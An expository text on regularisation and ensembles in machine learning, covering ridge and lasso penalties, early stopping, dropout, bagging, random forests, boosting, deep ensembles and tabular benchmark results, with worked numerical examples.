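With λ = 100, a direction with d² = 900 keeps 90% of its least-squares weight, a direction with d² = 100 keeps half, and a direction with d² = 1 keeps about 1%. The variance of a least-squares weight is s/d², where s is the noise variance, so noise distorts the weights most in narrow directions, where d² is small. The difference between two near-duplicate features is a very narrow direction, which is why their weights can reach 101 and −99.

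The same factors give the size of the generalisation gap. Least squares reproduces all the noise that falls in each of its p directions. Ridge regression reproduces only the fraction d²/(d² + λ), so the covariances between labels and their own predictions add up to s times the sum of those fractions. Dividing by s gives

effective number of parameters = sum of d²/(d² + λ) over all directions.

The effective number of parameters falls from p, when λ is zero, towards zero as λ grows. On fresh labels at the same inputs, the generalisation gap is 2s/n times this number.

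### What the penalty does to the fifty-feature example

In the earlier problem with 50 features, 100 examples and a noise variance of 1, if the data spread equally in every direction and λ equals d², the penalty halves every weight. The model then has 25 effective parameters and a gap of 2 × 25/100 = 0.50, compared with 1.00 for plain least squares.

The error on fresh labels has three parts. The noise in the new label contributes 1. The noise that the fit absorbed is half as large as before, so its variance is a quarter of the former 0.50, or 0.125. The last part is bias. On average the model predicts half of each true value and misses the other half, so the squared miss is M/4, where M is the mean square of the signal, meaning the average of the squared true values. In total,

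error on fresh labels = 1.125 + M/4.

Plain least squares has an error of 1.50, so this penalty lowers the error only if M is below 1.5. The gap is 0.50 whatever M is, because the bias adds M/4 to both the training error and the test error. When the signal is strong enough that M exceeds 1.5, the penalty still halves the gap but makes the predictions worse.

A weaker penalty would do better in that case. If every weight keeps a fraction c of its least-squares value, the error is 1 + c²/2 + (1 − c)²M, which is lowest at c = M/(M + 0.5).

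| Mean square of signal (M) | No penalty | Weights halved | Best fraction to keep | Error at best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.50 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 1.38 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.88 | 0.86 | 1.43 |

The best fraction is always below 1, so some penalty always helps, though the gain is small when the signal is strong. Hoerl and Kennard proved a general version for the expected squared distance between the estimated and the true weights. As λ rises from zero, the variance falls immediately, while the squared bias grows in proportion to λ² and so barely changes at first. Some positive λ must therefore beat least squares. They showed that this holds for any λ below s/a², where a is the largest true weight along any axis.

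Nobody knows a in advance, so the theorem guarantees that a good penalty exists without identifying it. Hoerl and Kennard thought no automatic rule could identify it. They plotted the weights against λ and looked for a value where the weights had settled down, implausible signs had flipped, and the training error was still reasonable. Today people use cross-validation. The leave-one-out version needs no refitting for ridge regression either. In the fifty-feature example, the weight of a label in its own prediction averages 0.25 with the penalty, instead of 0.50. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, simulated a similar problem with 100 examples and 54 features. The least-squares weights were wild, the ridge weights were much closer to the truth, and leave-one-out cross-validation found a reasonable λ.

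The ridge penalty also gives a solution to some fits that otherwise have none. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. If some line separates the training classes perfectly, doubling the weights that define it always improves the fit, so no finite weights are best. Adding the penalty with any positive λ makes the best weights finite. In neural networks, the penalty takes the form of weight decay. The slope of λw² is 2λw, so at each step of plain gradient descent the penalty shrinks every weight by the same small fraction.

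### The L1 penalty and exact zeros

Ridge regression keeps every feature, which makes a model with hundreds of them hard to interpret. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, replaced ridge's sum of squared weights (the L2 penalty) with the sum of their absolute values (the L1 penalty).

If the features do not overlap and each has d² = 1, the lasso chooses each weight w to minimise (w − b)² + λ|w|, where b is the feature's least-squares weight. For positive b, raising w from 0 by a tiny amount ε lowers the first term by about 2bε and raises the second by λε. When b is less than λ/2, the sum increases, so w stays at exactly zero. When b is larger, w rises until the two slopes balance, at w = b − λ/2.

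An L1 penalty with λ = 2 turns least-squares weights of 5, 1.5 and 0.4 into 4, 0.5 and 0, while a ridge penalty with λ = 1 turns them into 2.5, 0.75 and 0.2. The slope of the ridge penalty falls to zero as a weight approaches zero, so ridge regression shrinks small weights without removing them. The slope of the L1 penalty has the same magnitude for every nonzero weight, so it can push small weights to zero.

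When features overlap, there is no such formula, but the case of two weights shows why some weights become zero. All pairs with |w₁| + |w₂| below some limit form a diamond, whose corners lie where one weight is zero. The pairs that fit the data equally well form ellipses around the least-squares solution. As the ellipses grow, they often touch the diamond first at a corner. The corresponding shape for ridge regression is a disc, which has no corners.

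Searching for the best features normally uses extra effective parameters. With the lasso, however, the effective number of parameters equals, on average, the number of nonzero weights, because shrinking those weights compensates for the search.

One of Tibshirani's simulations had 20 examples and eight features, three of which mattered. The lasso tended to keep a few useless features, so it selected exactly the right three in only 2.5% of runs, compared with 24% for best-subset selection. But subset selection tended to drop useful features, so its choice included all three in only 53.5% of runs, compared with 95.5% for the lasso.

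### A penalty as a prior belief

Bayesian statistics gives these penalties a second meaning. Suppose that, before seeing any data, someone believes each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a set of weights after seeing the data is proportional to the probability of the data given the weights, times the prior probability of the weights. With normal noise of variance s, the negative logarithm of this product is, up to a constant,

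(sum of squared errors)/2s + (sum of squared weights)/2v.

Multiplying by 2s gives the ridge objective with λ = s/v. The ridge weights are therefore the most probable weights given the data and this prior, and also the mean of the posterior distribution. The penalty should be stronger when the data are noisier or the true weights are smaller.

Replacing the normal prior on the weights with a double-exponential one, whose log density falls with |w| instead of w², gives the lasso. The double-exponential prior puts more of its mass close to zero and far from it, so it suits problems with a few large effects among many negligible ones, while the normal prior suits many effects of moderate size. The match between prior and penalty is a little looser for the lasso, because it finds only the most probable weights, and an average over the plausible weights would contain no exact zeros.

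Hoerl and Kennard mention the Bayesian reading, but note that people who dislike treating weights as random can regard ridge regression as a limit on the size of the weights. For every λ, some cap on the sum of squared weights gives the same fit. The prior is still useful because it makes the penalty's assumption explicit, and Tibshirani used simulations to measure what happens when that assumption is wrong. The table shows the median squared error of the predictions against the noise-free true values, for problems with 20 examples and eight correlated features. Tibshirani chose the strength of each method by cross-validation.

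| Method | Eight weights of 0.85 | One weight of 5, seven of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 6.50 | 2.89 |
| Ridge | 2.30 | 3.53 |
| Lasso | 5.30 | 0.89 |
| Best subset | 9.05 | 0.64 |

With many small effects, ridge regression cut the error by almost two thirds, while subset selection did worse than plain least squares. With a single large effect, the order reversed, and ridge regression did worse than plain least squares even with a tuned penalty.

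Ridge regression can beat the lasso even when many of the true weights are zero. In a larger simulation, 20 of the 40 true weights were zero and all the features were correlated, but ridge regression had a lower error (57.4) than the lasso (64.9), and both did far better than least squares (137.3). Ridge regression spreads the weight across correlated features and gives identical features identical weights. Hastie gives document classification as a case where this helps, because several words with the same meaning provide the same evidence and a method that selects among them has to drop some. The elastic net, which mixes the two penalties, selects features but handles correlated ones better than the lasso does.

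### Early stopping, dropout and data augmentation

Neural network training can favour simple solutions in other ways, several of which amount to ridge regression when the model is linear.

Early stopping means ending the training before the model has fitted the data as well as it can. Gradient descent starts with weights at or near zero and improves them in small steps. Along one axis of the data, with step size η, each step covers a fraction ηd² of the remaining distance to the least-squares weight. After t steps, the weight has reached

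least-squares weight × (1 − (1 − ηd²)ᵗ).

Gradient descent recovers the weights quickly in wide directions and slowly in narrow ones. With η = 0.01, 69 steps recover the whole weight in a direction with d² = 100, half of it where d² = 1, and 0.7% where d² = 0.01. A ridge penalty with λ = 1 keeps 99%, 50% and 1% in the same three directions. The two methods do not match exactly, but in both the narrow, noisy directions contribute least. In the narrow directions, λ corresponds to about 1/(ηt), so training for longer acts like weakening the penalty.

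Early stopping can try every stopping point in a single training run, while ridge regression needs a separate fit for each λ. The practitioner checks the validation loss during training and keeps the model for which it was lowest. In a neural network, the equivalence between early stopping and ridge regression is only a rough guide, because the important directions change as training proceeds.

Dropout switches off each unit of a network at random during training, with probability q, and multiplies the surviving units by 1/(1 − q) to keep the average signal the same. All units stay on when the trained network makes predictions. Hastie works out the effect for a linear model in which dropout acts on the features. During training, each prediction has the same average as without dropout, but it varies randomly with variance q/(1 − q) times the sum of x²w² over the features. The expected squared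 error is therefore the ordinary squared error plus this variance. Summed over the training examples, the variance becomes a penalty on each squared weight, proportional to q/(1 − q) and to the sum of the squared values of its feature.

This is a ridge penalty that adjusts to the scale of each feature. At q = 0.5 the factor q/(1 − q) is 1, so in the fifty-feature example, if the features do not overlap, λ equals d² and dropping half the features at random has the same average effect as halving every weight. Inside a deep network, dropout also removes intermediate units, and the remaining units have to compensate, so no unit can rely too heavily on any other single unit.

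Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples with the same labels. Hastie shows that making many copies of the data and adding random noise of variance λ/n to every feature gives approximately the ridge solution. The noise raises the average squared error of each example by λ/n times the sum of squared weights, which adds up to the ridge penalty over n examples. Fitting plain least squares after adding p invented examples, one for each feature, gives the ridge solution exactly. Each invented example has a label of zero, a value of √λ for its feature and zero for all the others, so it adds λw² to the total squared error, where w is that feature's weight.

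In image recognition, people alter the training images in ways that don't change the label, such as small rotations, shifts and changes of colour. Hastie calls this a form of ridge regularisation by analogy. The analogy is incomplete, because random noise penalises all directions alike, whereas these alterations are based on specific knowledge of which changes do not matter.

### Wilson's case against hard limits

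The approach so far treats a penalty as a fix for a model with too many parameters. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) goes further and argues that people should deliberately choose very flexible models and rely on soft inductive biases, which favour some solutions over others without ruling any out, as a hard restriction would. He considers hard restrictions unnecessary and arguably undesirable, because real data have complicated structure that a model should be able to represent.

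Wilson's running example is a polynomial, a weighted sum of powers of x. He uses a high order, rather than the low order usually chosen to avoid overfitting, and adds a penalty of γʲ times the squared weight of xʲ, where γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, the penalty on the weight of x² is 4 times its square, and on the weight of x¹⁵ it is 32,768 times its square. When the data lie on a straight line, the fit uses the first two terms, because they explain the data with the smallest penalty. It uses higher terms only when the lower ones can't explain the data.

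Wilson compared three models: a 2nd-order polynomial, a 15th-order one, and a 15th-order one with this growing penalty. He fitted each to data from three functions of different complexity, over a range of training-set sizes, and averaged the test results over 100 fits. The penalised polynomial did as well as or better than the other two for every function and every size. It matched the 2nd-order model on small samples and the unpenalised 15th-order model on large ones. A 150th-order version of the penalised model could fit pure noise perfectly and still gave reasonable curves for structured data.

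The form of the penalty matters. Christopher Bishop's well-known textbook compares polynomials by the probability that each would generate the training data if its weights were drawn from the prior, and an intermediate order scores highest. Wilson argues that this result comes from a poor prior. The textbook gives every weight the same normal prior, which is equivalent to ridge regression, and a high-order polynomial with such weights almost never produces realistic data. If the prior is narrower for the weights on higher-order terms, the comparison can favour an arbitrarily high order.

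Theory supports the general idea. In one version of the bound for a finite set of models, each model gets a share of prior probability before anyone sees the data, and the logarithm of one over the chosen model's share replaces ln M. An enormous set of models then does not loosen the bound if the one that training selects had a large share. Bounds based on how far a trained network can be compressed also start from this version. Wilson measures the flexibility a network uses with the same sum as the effective number of parameters, but with the curvature of the training loss in place of d², so directions in which the loss barely changes add almost nothing.

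Wilson also applies the argument to architecture. A soft version of a convolutional network would start with a fully connected network and penalise both the connections that a convolutional network lacks and the differences between weights that it would share. In earlier work with Finzi and Benton, he tested a more practical method of this kind on symmetries. On molecules, whose properties do not change under rotation, the soft version often did as well as a network with the symmetry built in, and became almost perfectly symmetric after training on little data. When the data had only an approximate symmetry or none, it did much better than the network with the symmetry built in.

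### The reply, and the price of a penalty

A correct hard constraint takes less memory and computation than a soft one. The convolutional layer described earlier has nine weights, while a softly constrained layer would have to store and train all 614,656 and pull most of them towards zero. The hard constraint also has no λ to tune, so it needs no validation data or repeated training runs for that purpose.

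A hard constraint can also be more accurate. In Tibshirani's problem with a single large weight, someone who knew which feature mattered could fit that feature alone. If the inputs are normally distributed, the expected error from 20 examples would be about 0.2, compared with 0.89 for the lasso and 3.53 for ridge regression. The formula behind the 0.2 estimate gives 2.9 for least squares on all eight features, close to the simulated 2.89. A soft bias loses some of its benefit because the model still has to learn what the hard constraint builds in.

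Wilson's polynomial experiment does not test this reply, because it compares the penalised model with only two fixed orders, one too inflexible for the harder functions and the other too flexible for small samples. A practitioner who believes in hard limits would have tried every order and kept the one with the lowest validation error. The molecule results are better evidence, since there the hard constraint was exactly right and the soft version usually matched it, leaving only a difference in computation. When nobody is sure that a constraint is true, as is usually the case, Wilson has the stronger argument.

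A penalty constrains the model less as the amount of data grows, while a hard limit stays the same until someone loosens it. In the formula d²/(d² + λ), the spread d² grows with the number of examples while λ stays fixed. The Bayesian value of λ, s/v, does not depend on the sample size either. A direction with d² = 100 and λ = 100 keeps half its weight. With a hundred times as much data, d² is 10,000 and the direction keeps 99%.

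Starting with too many parameters does little harm if the penalty is right. Hastie fitted smooth curves to 100 examples with nine inputs, raising the number of parameters from 10 to 271. The test error of plain least squares rose sharply as the number of parameters approached 100, while the error of ridge regression with the best λ stayed fairly flat throughout. The ridge error was lowest at about 20 parameters, so in this case the additional flexibility did no harm but didn't improve the predictions.

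The strength of the penalty still has to be chosen, and in the fifty-feature example a bad choice was worse than no penalty. When a network takes weeks to train, people often copy a value from earlier work, and for weight decay in large language models it is not obvious what effect that value has.

Even a well-chosen penalty introduces bias. The lasso shrinks a weight of 5 by as much as a weight of 1.5, although the larger one is clearly not noise. Hastie notes that this bias does less harm in classification than in predicting quantities. A filter that labels an email spam when its score is above zero makes the same decisions if every score is halved, but a house-price model with halved weights is badly wrong.

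The more serious failure is a penalty based on a wrong assumption. Ridge regression assumes that the labels vary mostly along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Suppose one word appears in half of 1,000 emails and another in only ten, and the rare word is an almost certain sign of spam. If the words are unrelated and λ is 50, the common word keeps 83% of its unpenalised weight and the rare one 17%. Rescaling the features to equal spread fixes this for single words, but not when the evidence lies in a narrow combination of features, such as a small difference between two nearly identical measurements. Augmentation can fail in the same way. Turning images upside down is harmless for photographs of cells, but it makes a handwritten 6 look like a 9. Validation data will show that such a model predicts badly, but lowering λ only weakens the wrong assumption and does not correct it.

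## The case for averaging many models

Limits and penalties restrain a single model. In the 1990s Leo Breiman, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for training many unrestrained models instead. A deep decision tree that fits every training example has little bias, because it can follow almost any pattern, but a slightly different training set would produce a very different tree. Breiman proposed growing many such trees on slightly different data and averaging their predictions, so that errors that vary from tree to tree largely cancel. Models combined in this way are called an ensemble.

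### How much variance an average removes

Take M models and a single input. Suppose that each model's prediction has variance v over the possible training runs, and that any two predictions have correlation r. The variance of their sum adds up the covariances of every prediction with itself and with every other. The M covariances of a prediction with itself are v each, and the remaining M(M − 1) are rv each. The average is the sum divided by M, so its variance is this total divided by M²:

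variance of the average = rv + (1 − r)v/M.

With v = 1, r = 0.3 and M = 10, the variance is 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37. Adding models shrinks only the second term, so the variance cannot fall below 0.3.

| Models | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

Once an ensemble has ten or so members, making them less alike helps more than adding others, and it can help even if each member gets worse. Suppose a change to the training raises each member's variance v from 1 to 1.2 but lowers the correlation r between members from 0.3 to 0.2. The floor rv, which is the variance that remains however many members are averaged, drops from 0.30 to 0.24.

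Training each model on its own independent dataset would reduce the correlation r between models to zero, but according to the University of Toronto notes, anyone with ten datasets would do better to merge them into one. Practical methods instead add some randomness to training and accept a positive correlation.

Averaging models does not reduce bias. Models that come from the same training procedure have the same expected prediction, and so does their average. This is why Breiman let the trees overfit. Pruning a tree lowers its variance but adds some bias, and averaging can reduce the variance later but not the bias.

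### Why the average beats the typical member

Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published an identity in 1995 that needs no assumption about where the predictions came from. Let F be the average of several predictions for an input with label y. Each member's miss, f − y, is the sum of f − F and F − y. Square this and average over the members. The cross term vanishes, because the members' distances from their own average sum to zero, which leaves

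squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − mean squared distance of the members from F.

Krogh and Vedelsby called the last term the ambiguity. Suppose three models predict 8, 10 and 15 for a label of 10. Their squared errors are 4, 0 and 25, with a mean of 9.67. The average prediction is 11, so its squared error is 1, and the ambiguity is 8.67.

The ambiguity is never negative, so the averaged model's error is never greater than the mean error of its members. It can be greater than the best member's error, as it is here, where the second model was exactly right. But averaging doesn't require knowing in advance which model is best.

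The same guarantee holds for any convex loss, meaning one for which the loss of an averaged prediction is at most the average of the separate losses. Squared error is convex, and so is the log loss that most classifiers minimise. The Toronto notes point out that the guarantee holds even if the predictions are numbers picked at random.

Majority voting can raise the error rate as well as lower it. Suppose three spam filters vote on three emails, and each filter is wrong about a different one. Every filter has an error rate of 33%, but the majority is right every time. If each filter is instead right about only one email, and that email is different for each filter, every filter has an error rate of 67% and the majority is always wrong. Voting amplifies the members' tendency to be right or wrong, so it needs members that are right more often than not.

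### Bagging and random forests

Breiman's first method, from 1996, was bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating. It draws a bootstrap sample, which is a set of n examples picked at random with replacement from the n training examples, and trains a model on it. It repeats this many times, then averages the models' predictions, or takes a vote if the predictions are classes.

A bootstrap sample of n draws from n training examples leaves out any given example with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows, so each sample holds about 63% of the distinct examples, some of them more than once. Predicting each example using only the models that were not trained on it gives an estimate of the ensemble's error. This out-of-bag estimate serves the same purpose as cross-validation without any extra training.

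Breiman tested bagging on an artificial problem with three classes and 21 noisy features, where the lowest possible error is about 14%. With 300 training examples, a single tree was wrong about 29% of the time and 50 bagged trees about 19%. Ten trees already gave about 22%, and using more than 25 barely reduced the error further, much as the variance formula predicts. In regression, bagging cut the mean squared error on Boston house prices from about 20 to about 12.

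Breiman also bagged a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, and its error did not change. The nearest example appears in 63% of the bootstrap samples, so its label wins almost every vote and the ensemble gives the same answer as the single model. He concluded that bagging helps unstable methods, whose predictions change a lot when the training data change a little.

Bagged trees still resemble each other, because they tend to use the same few strong features for their first splits. Breiman's random forests, published in 2001, add a second source of randomness by letting each split use only a small random subset of the features. This makes each tree less accurate but also makes the trees less correlated. On a dataset of images of capital letters, the individual trees misclassified about 20% of the images and the forest about 3.5%.

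Breiman also proved a bound on the true error of a forest:

true error ≤ correlation × (1 − strength²)/strength².

The strength is the right answer's average lead over the most popular wrong one, as a share of the votes. The bound is loose, but it reduces the design problem to two numbers, strength and correlation, and halving the correlation halves the bound. Breiman also showed that the error approaches a limit as the number of trees grows, so growing too many is not a concern.

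Random forests became popular partly because they give good results with default settings. Barkov, Schmidinger and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Neural Networks for Small Tabular Datasets*, say this is one reason forests are the most widely used method for predicting soil properties from sensor data, where a field may supply only a few dozen samples. In their comparison on 31 soil datasets with 30 to 460 samples each, however, recent neural networks beat the classical methods, including forests, on most tasks.

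### Averaging lowers error without narrowing the gap at the same inputs

It is natural to assume that averaging works by shrinking the generalisation gap. Under squared error, and on fresh labels at the training inputs, it doesn't. The gap there is 2/n times the sum of the covariances between each label and its own prediction. A label's covariance with an average of predictions is the average of its covariances with each of them, so

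gap of the average = average of the members' gaps.

For linear predictors, whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels, the effective numbers of parameters therefore average too. In the earlier example, least-squares fits with 10 and 50 features had gaps of 0.20 and 1.00, so their average has 30 effective parameters and a gap of 0.60.

In the Krogh–Vedelsby identity, the ambiguity depends only on the models' predictions, so it is the same for the training labels as for fresh labels at the same inputs. Averaging therefore lowers the training error and the error on fresh labels by that amount, and the difference between them doesn't change.

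Nearest-neighbour prediction is an example. Here it predicts a quantity, so the ensemble averages its members' predictions instead of taking a vote. Assume that the true value hardly changes between neighbouring inputs, so that only the noise, which has variance 1, matters.

| Predictor | Training error | Error on fresh labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, all the data | 0.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
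| One model, bootstrap sample | 0.74 | 2.00 | 1.26 |
| Average of many such models | 0.20 | 1.46 | 1.26 |

At the training inputs, the model trained on all the data behaves like the lookup table. A model trained on a bootstrap sample has an example's own label only 63% of the time and otherwise copies a neighbour's, which narrows the gap to 2 × 0.63. The averaged model puts a weight of 0.63 on the example's own label, 0.23 on the nearest neighbour's, 0.09 on the next and so on, so much of the noise cancels. Averaging lowers the training and test errors by 0.54 each, which leaves the gap unchanged.

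Members may disagree more at new inputs than at the inputs they trained on. If every member fits the same training data exactly, they all agree at the training inputs, so the ambiguity there is zero. Averaging then leaves the training error at zero and lowers the true error by the ambiguity at new inputs, which shrinks the gap by the same amount. Ensembles of large neural networks are close to this case.

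### Boosting

Boosting also combines many models, but it trains them in sequence so that each one corrects the errors of the ones before it. Barkov and colleagues describe the usual form for trees. The first prediction is a constant, such as the mean price of all the houses. A small tree then learns to predict the residuals, the differences between the labels and the current predictions. The method adds a fraction of that tree's output to the current predictions, computes new residuals and fits the next tree.

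Small trees have high bias and low variance, the reverse of Breiman's deep trees, and boosting mainly reduces the bias. Suppose each round recovers a tenth of what is still missing along some direction. After k rounds the model has recovered 1 − 0.9ᵏ of the total, which is 65% after ten rounds and 99.5% after fifty. The formula for early stopping has the same form. With enough rounds the model also reproduces the noise, and the generalisation gap widens. So the number of rounds, unlike the number of trees in a forest, needs tuning on validation data.

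Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire's AdaBoost, the best-known early version, seemed to break this rule. It gives every training example a weight, fits a simple classifier, and measures the classifier's weighted error e. The classifier's vote is ½ ln((1 − e)/e), so a more accurate one counts for more. The method then raises the weights of the examples the classifier got wrong and repeats. If every classifier has a weighted error of 30%, the combined classifier's training error is at most 0.917 to the power of the number of rounds. After 100 rounds that limit is about 0.016%, so the combined classifier makes no mistakes on 1,000 training examples.

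In an experiment on images of letters, boosted trees reached zero training error after five rounds, when their test error was 8.4%. The test error kept falling, to 3.1% after 1,000 rounds, even though the training error was already zero. Schapire, Freund, Peter Bartlett and Wee Sun Lee explained this in 1998 using margins. The margin of an example is the share of the vote for the right label minus the largest share for a wrong one, so with two labels a 51–49 vote has a margin of 0.02 and a 95–5 vote has a margin of 0.90. Between round 5 and round 100, the smallest margin in the training set rose from 0.14 to 0.52. Schapire and his colleagues proved a bound on the true error that depends on the training margins, the number of examples and the capacity of the simple classifiers, but not on how many classifiers vote.

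Breiman tested this explanation by building a boosting method that makes the minimum margin as large as possible. It produced larger margins than AdaBoost but had a higher test error. In 2006, Lev Reyzin and Schapire found that his method had grown deeper trees, which raise the bound on test error. When they limited both methods to trees with a single split, Breiman's still had a larger minimum margin, but AdaBoost had larger margins on most examples. These results are consistent with a weaker version of the theory, in which the whole distribution of margins matters.

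Margins do not protect AdaBoost from wrong labels. At a weighted error of 30%, each round multiplies the weight of a misclassified example by 2.33 relative to a correctly classified one. If ten classifiers in a row correctly classify a mislabelled email, AdaBoost counts each prediction as an error, and the email ends up with about 4,800 times its original relative weight. Later classifiers then adjust to fit the wrong label.

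### Deep ensembles

Neural networks can differ even without bootstrap samples, because their training loss has many low points and networks that start from different random weights usually settle in different ones. In least squares, by contrast, training from two different starting points ends at the same weights, so averaging the two gains nothing. In 2017, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell of DeepMind proposed the standard method, which is to train a handful of networks, often five, on the full dataset from different random starts and average the probabilities they assign. Bootstrap samples tend to make such ensembles worse, because each network then trains on only 63% of the distinct examples.

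Averaging can also show when a prediction is uncertain. Suppose five networks trained to recognise digits are shown a letter. Each may give 90% to some digit, but if two predict 3 and the others predict 2, 5 and 8, the average gives no digit more than about 37%. "Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" tested this switch from digits to letters. Ensembles became less certain about the letters as members were added, while single networks often stayed confident. Measuring disagreement needs no labels, so people can monitor it after a model goes into use. However, it captures only the error that varies between members, so it misses mistakes that all the networks share.

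Averaging five networks takes five times as much computation as running one, and researchers still disagree about whether it works better than a single network five times the size. Averaging language models takes even more computation.

### Evidence from tables of data

The broadest current test of averaging is *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), which trained about 25 million models on 51 datasets of tabular data (data in rows and columns), selected from 1,053 candidates. For most of the 16 kinds of model, the researchers tried one default configuration and 200 random ones. They trained each configuration on eight folds and averaged the resulting eight models, so even the default entries are small ensembles. They then compared three versions: the default, the "tuned" configuration with the best cross-validation score, and a weighted average of several configurations, with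 weights chosen on the validation predictions.

They rank the methods by Elo rating, a system from chess, and set the default random forest to 1,000. A 400-point lead means winning about 91% of comparisons. The table shows some of the results at launch.

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and averaged | Seconds per 1,000 predictions, tuned | Same, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,246 | 1,349 | 1,569 | 0.49 | 10.26 |
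| TabM (neural network) | 1,348 | 1,455 | 1,552 | 0.17 | 1.47 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,206 | 1,450 | 1,532 | 0.33 | 2.64 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,432 | 1,475 | 1,489 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,201 | 0.09 | 0.77 |

Averaging improved every method, but by very different amounts. RealMLP gained 220 points, enough to beat its own best single configuration about 78% of the time, while CatBoost gained 14. CatBoost ranked first among tuned single configurations but fell behind the three models above it in the table after averaging. TabM is itself an ensemble that needs little compute, because its members share most of their weights within a single network that gives several predictions per input. An ensemble that mixed all the kinds of model beat every individual kind. The weights it gave to the models did not follow their leaderboard ranking, probably because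 the selection favours models that look better on validation data than they are. Choosing ensemble weights is a form of fitting, so it can also overfit.

The leaderboard has changed a great deal since then. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the version of late October 2026, which has 99 entries. It lists 23 kinds of model in both tuned and averaged form, and the averaged form ranks higher for all 23, by margins from 11 points for CatBoost to 105 for nearest neighbours. Yet the best averaged model that trains from scratch on each dataset, RealMLP, is in 21st place. Almost all the entries above it are tabular foundation models, which are networks trained in advance on huge numbers of other tables, mostly synthetic. Such a model reads the labelled rows of a new table as input and predicts the rest without further training. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), by the company Neuralk-AI,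 reports that by 16 November the board had 109 entries and the top twelve were all default configurations.

Averaging still plays a part in these networks. Most are trained to approximate an average over all the processes that might have generated the table, with each process weighted by its probability given the labelled rows, so a single network learns to imitate a very large ensemble. Many also explicitly average several predictions. Neuralk-AI's Seldon classifier, which ranks third on the classification board, runs eight times on each table, with the features reordered, rescaled or flipped in sign, and averages the results.

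Combining different foundation models may help further. AutoGluon is a tool that trains several kinds of model and combines them. According to its *Version 1.6.0* release notes, it scored 1,821 points on a reduced version of the benchmark, against 1,791 for TabFM, the strongest single model in the comparison. It also made its predictions in 7 seconds, while TabFM took 138. The comparison leaves out the models that led the full leaderboard in October and November.

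All 51 TabArena datasets suit a random split into training and test data. *Beyond IID* (2026), by the same group of researchers, added datasets where the test rows come later in time or from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. In its June comparison, tuned and averaged boosted trees and conventional neural networks still beat the open foundation models on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. Newer foundation models have since taken the top eleven places across the benchmark's 98 classification datasets, but that ranking does not separate out the grouped datasets.

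### Which models gain most

If averaging removes the part of the error that comes from overfitting, models that overfit more should gain more from it. Liu and Cropper (2025) measured this in *Symbolic Snapshot Ensembles* for a program that learns logical rules from examples. The program searches for an hour, improving its set of rules as it goes, and the user normally takes the last set. Liu and Cropper saved a snapshot each time the program found a new best set, then let all the snapshots vote, giving more weight to those that were short and made few training errors. This added less than 1% to the computation.

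The experiments covered 37 learning problems with three definitions of the "best" rules, making 111 tasks. The ensemble was significantly more accurate than the final set of rules on 45 tasks and less accurate on three. Almost all of the gain came from one definition, which puts avoiding missed positive cases ahead of everything else, including avoiding false alarms. Accuracy rose by an average of 11.8 percentage points under that definition, compared with 0.5 and 0.2 points under the other two.

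Overfitting was measured as the best snapshot's test accuracy minus the final snapshot's. Across the 111 tasks, this difference had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the ensemble's gain over the final snapshot. That figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because both quantities subtract the final snapshot's accuracy. If that snapshot happens to do badly on a particular test set, both rise together. Still, the ensemble clearly helped where the final snapshot was poor, and it came close to the best snapshot on nearly every task.

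Averaging is less clearly responsible, because the snapshots' weights depend on total errors and length, a better criterion than the one that went wrong. Bagging with three bootstrap samples used the faulty criterion for every member and averaged the members equally. It reached 59% accuracy, about the same as a single run, while the snapshot ensemble reached 71%. Three members is a small ensemble, but the result is consistent with all of them making the same mistake.

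### What averaging costs

Most remedies for overfitting add computation during training, but an ensemble also has to store all its members and run them for every prediction. In the TabArena results, averaging made RealMLP about 21 times slower than its best single configuration, and the other models in the table about eight times slower. This slowdown matters much more for a spam filter that handles millions of emails an hour than for a monthly credit report.

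A forest of averaged trees also cannot be read the way a small tree can, because nobody can follow 500 deep trees at once. People can still measure how much each feature matters to the forest overall, but that does not explain its prediction for a particular patient.

Finally, an ensemble keeps every error that its members have in common. An average of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so even a thousand linear models cannot represent the earlier rule that an email is spam if it has exactly one of two features. Boosting trees with a single split cannot learn the rule either, because no single split reduces the error in the first round. Members also share errors in the training data. If a company's staff have always labelled one customer's newsletters as spam by mistake, every bootstrap sample will contain those labels, and the trees will all make the same mistake.

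## The case for very large models that fit their training data exactly

Capacity limits and regularisation penalties keep a model from fitting its training data exactly, and averaging offsets the errors of models that do fit it. Mikhail Belkin, Peter Bartlett and other theorists argue that a single very large model often needs none of these remedies. They say that a model can fit every training example, including those with wrong labels, and still predict new cases well, and that adding parameters beyond the point of exact fit can lower its true error. Much of this research was meant to explain a 2016 experiment.

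### Networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on pictures whose labels they had replaced with random ones. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They used small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two fully connected networks, one with a single hidden layer of 512 units and the other with three. Each network had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, or 24 to 35 per training image.

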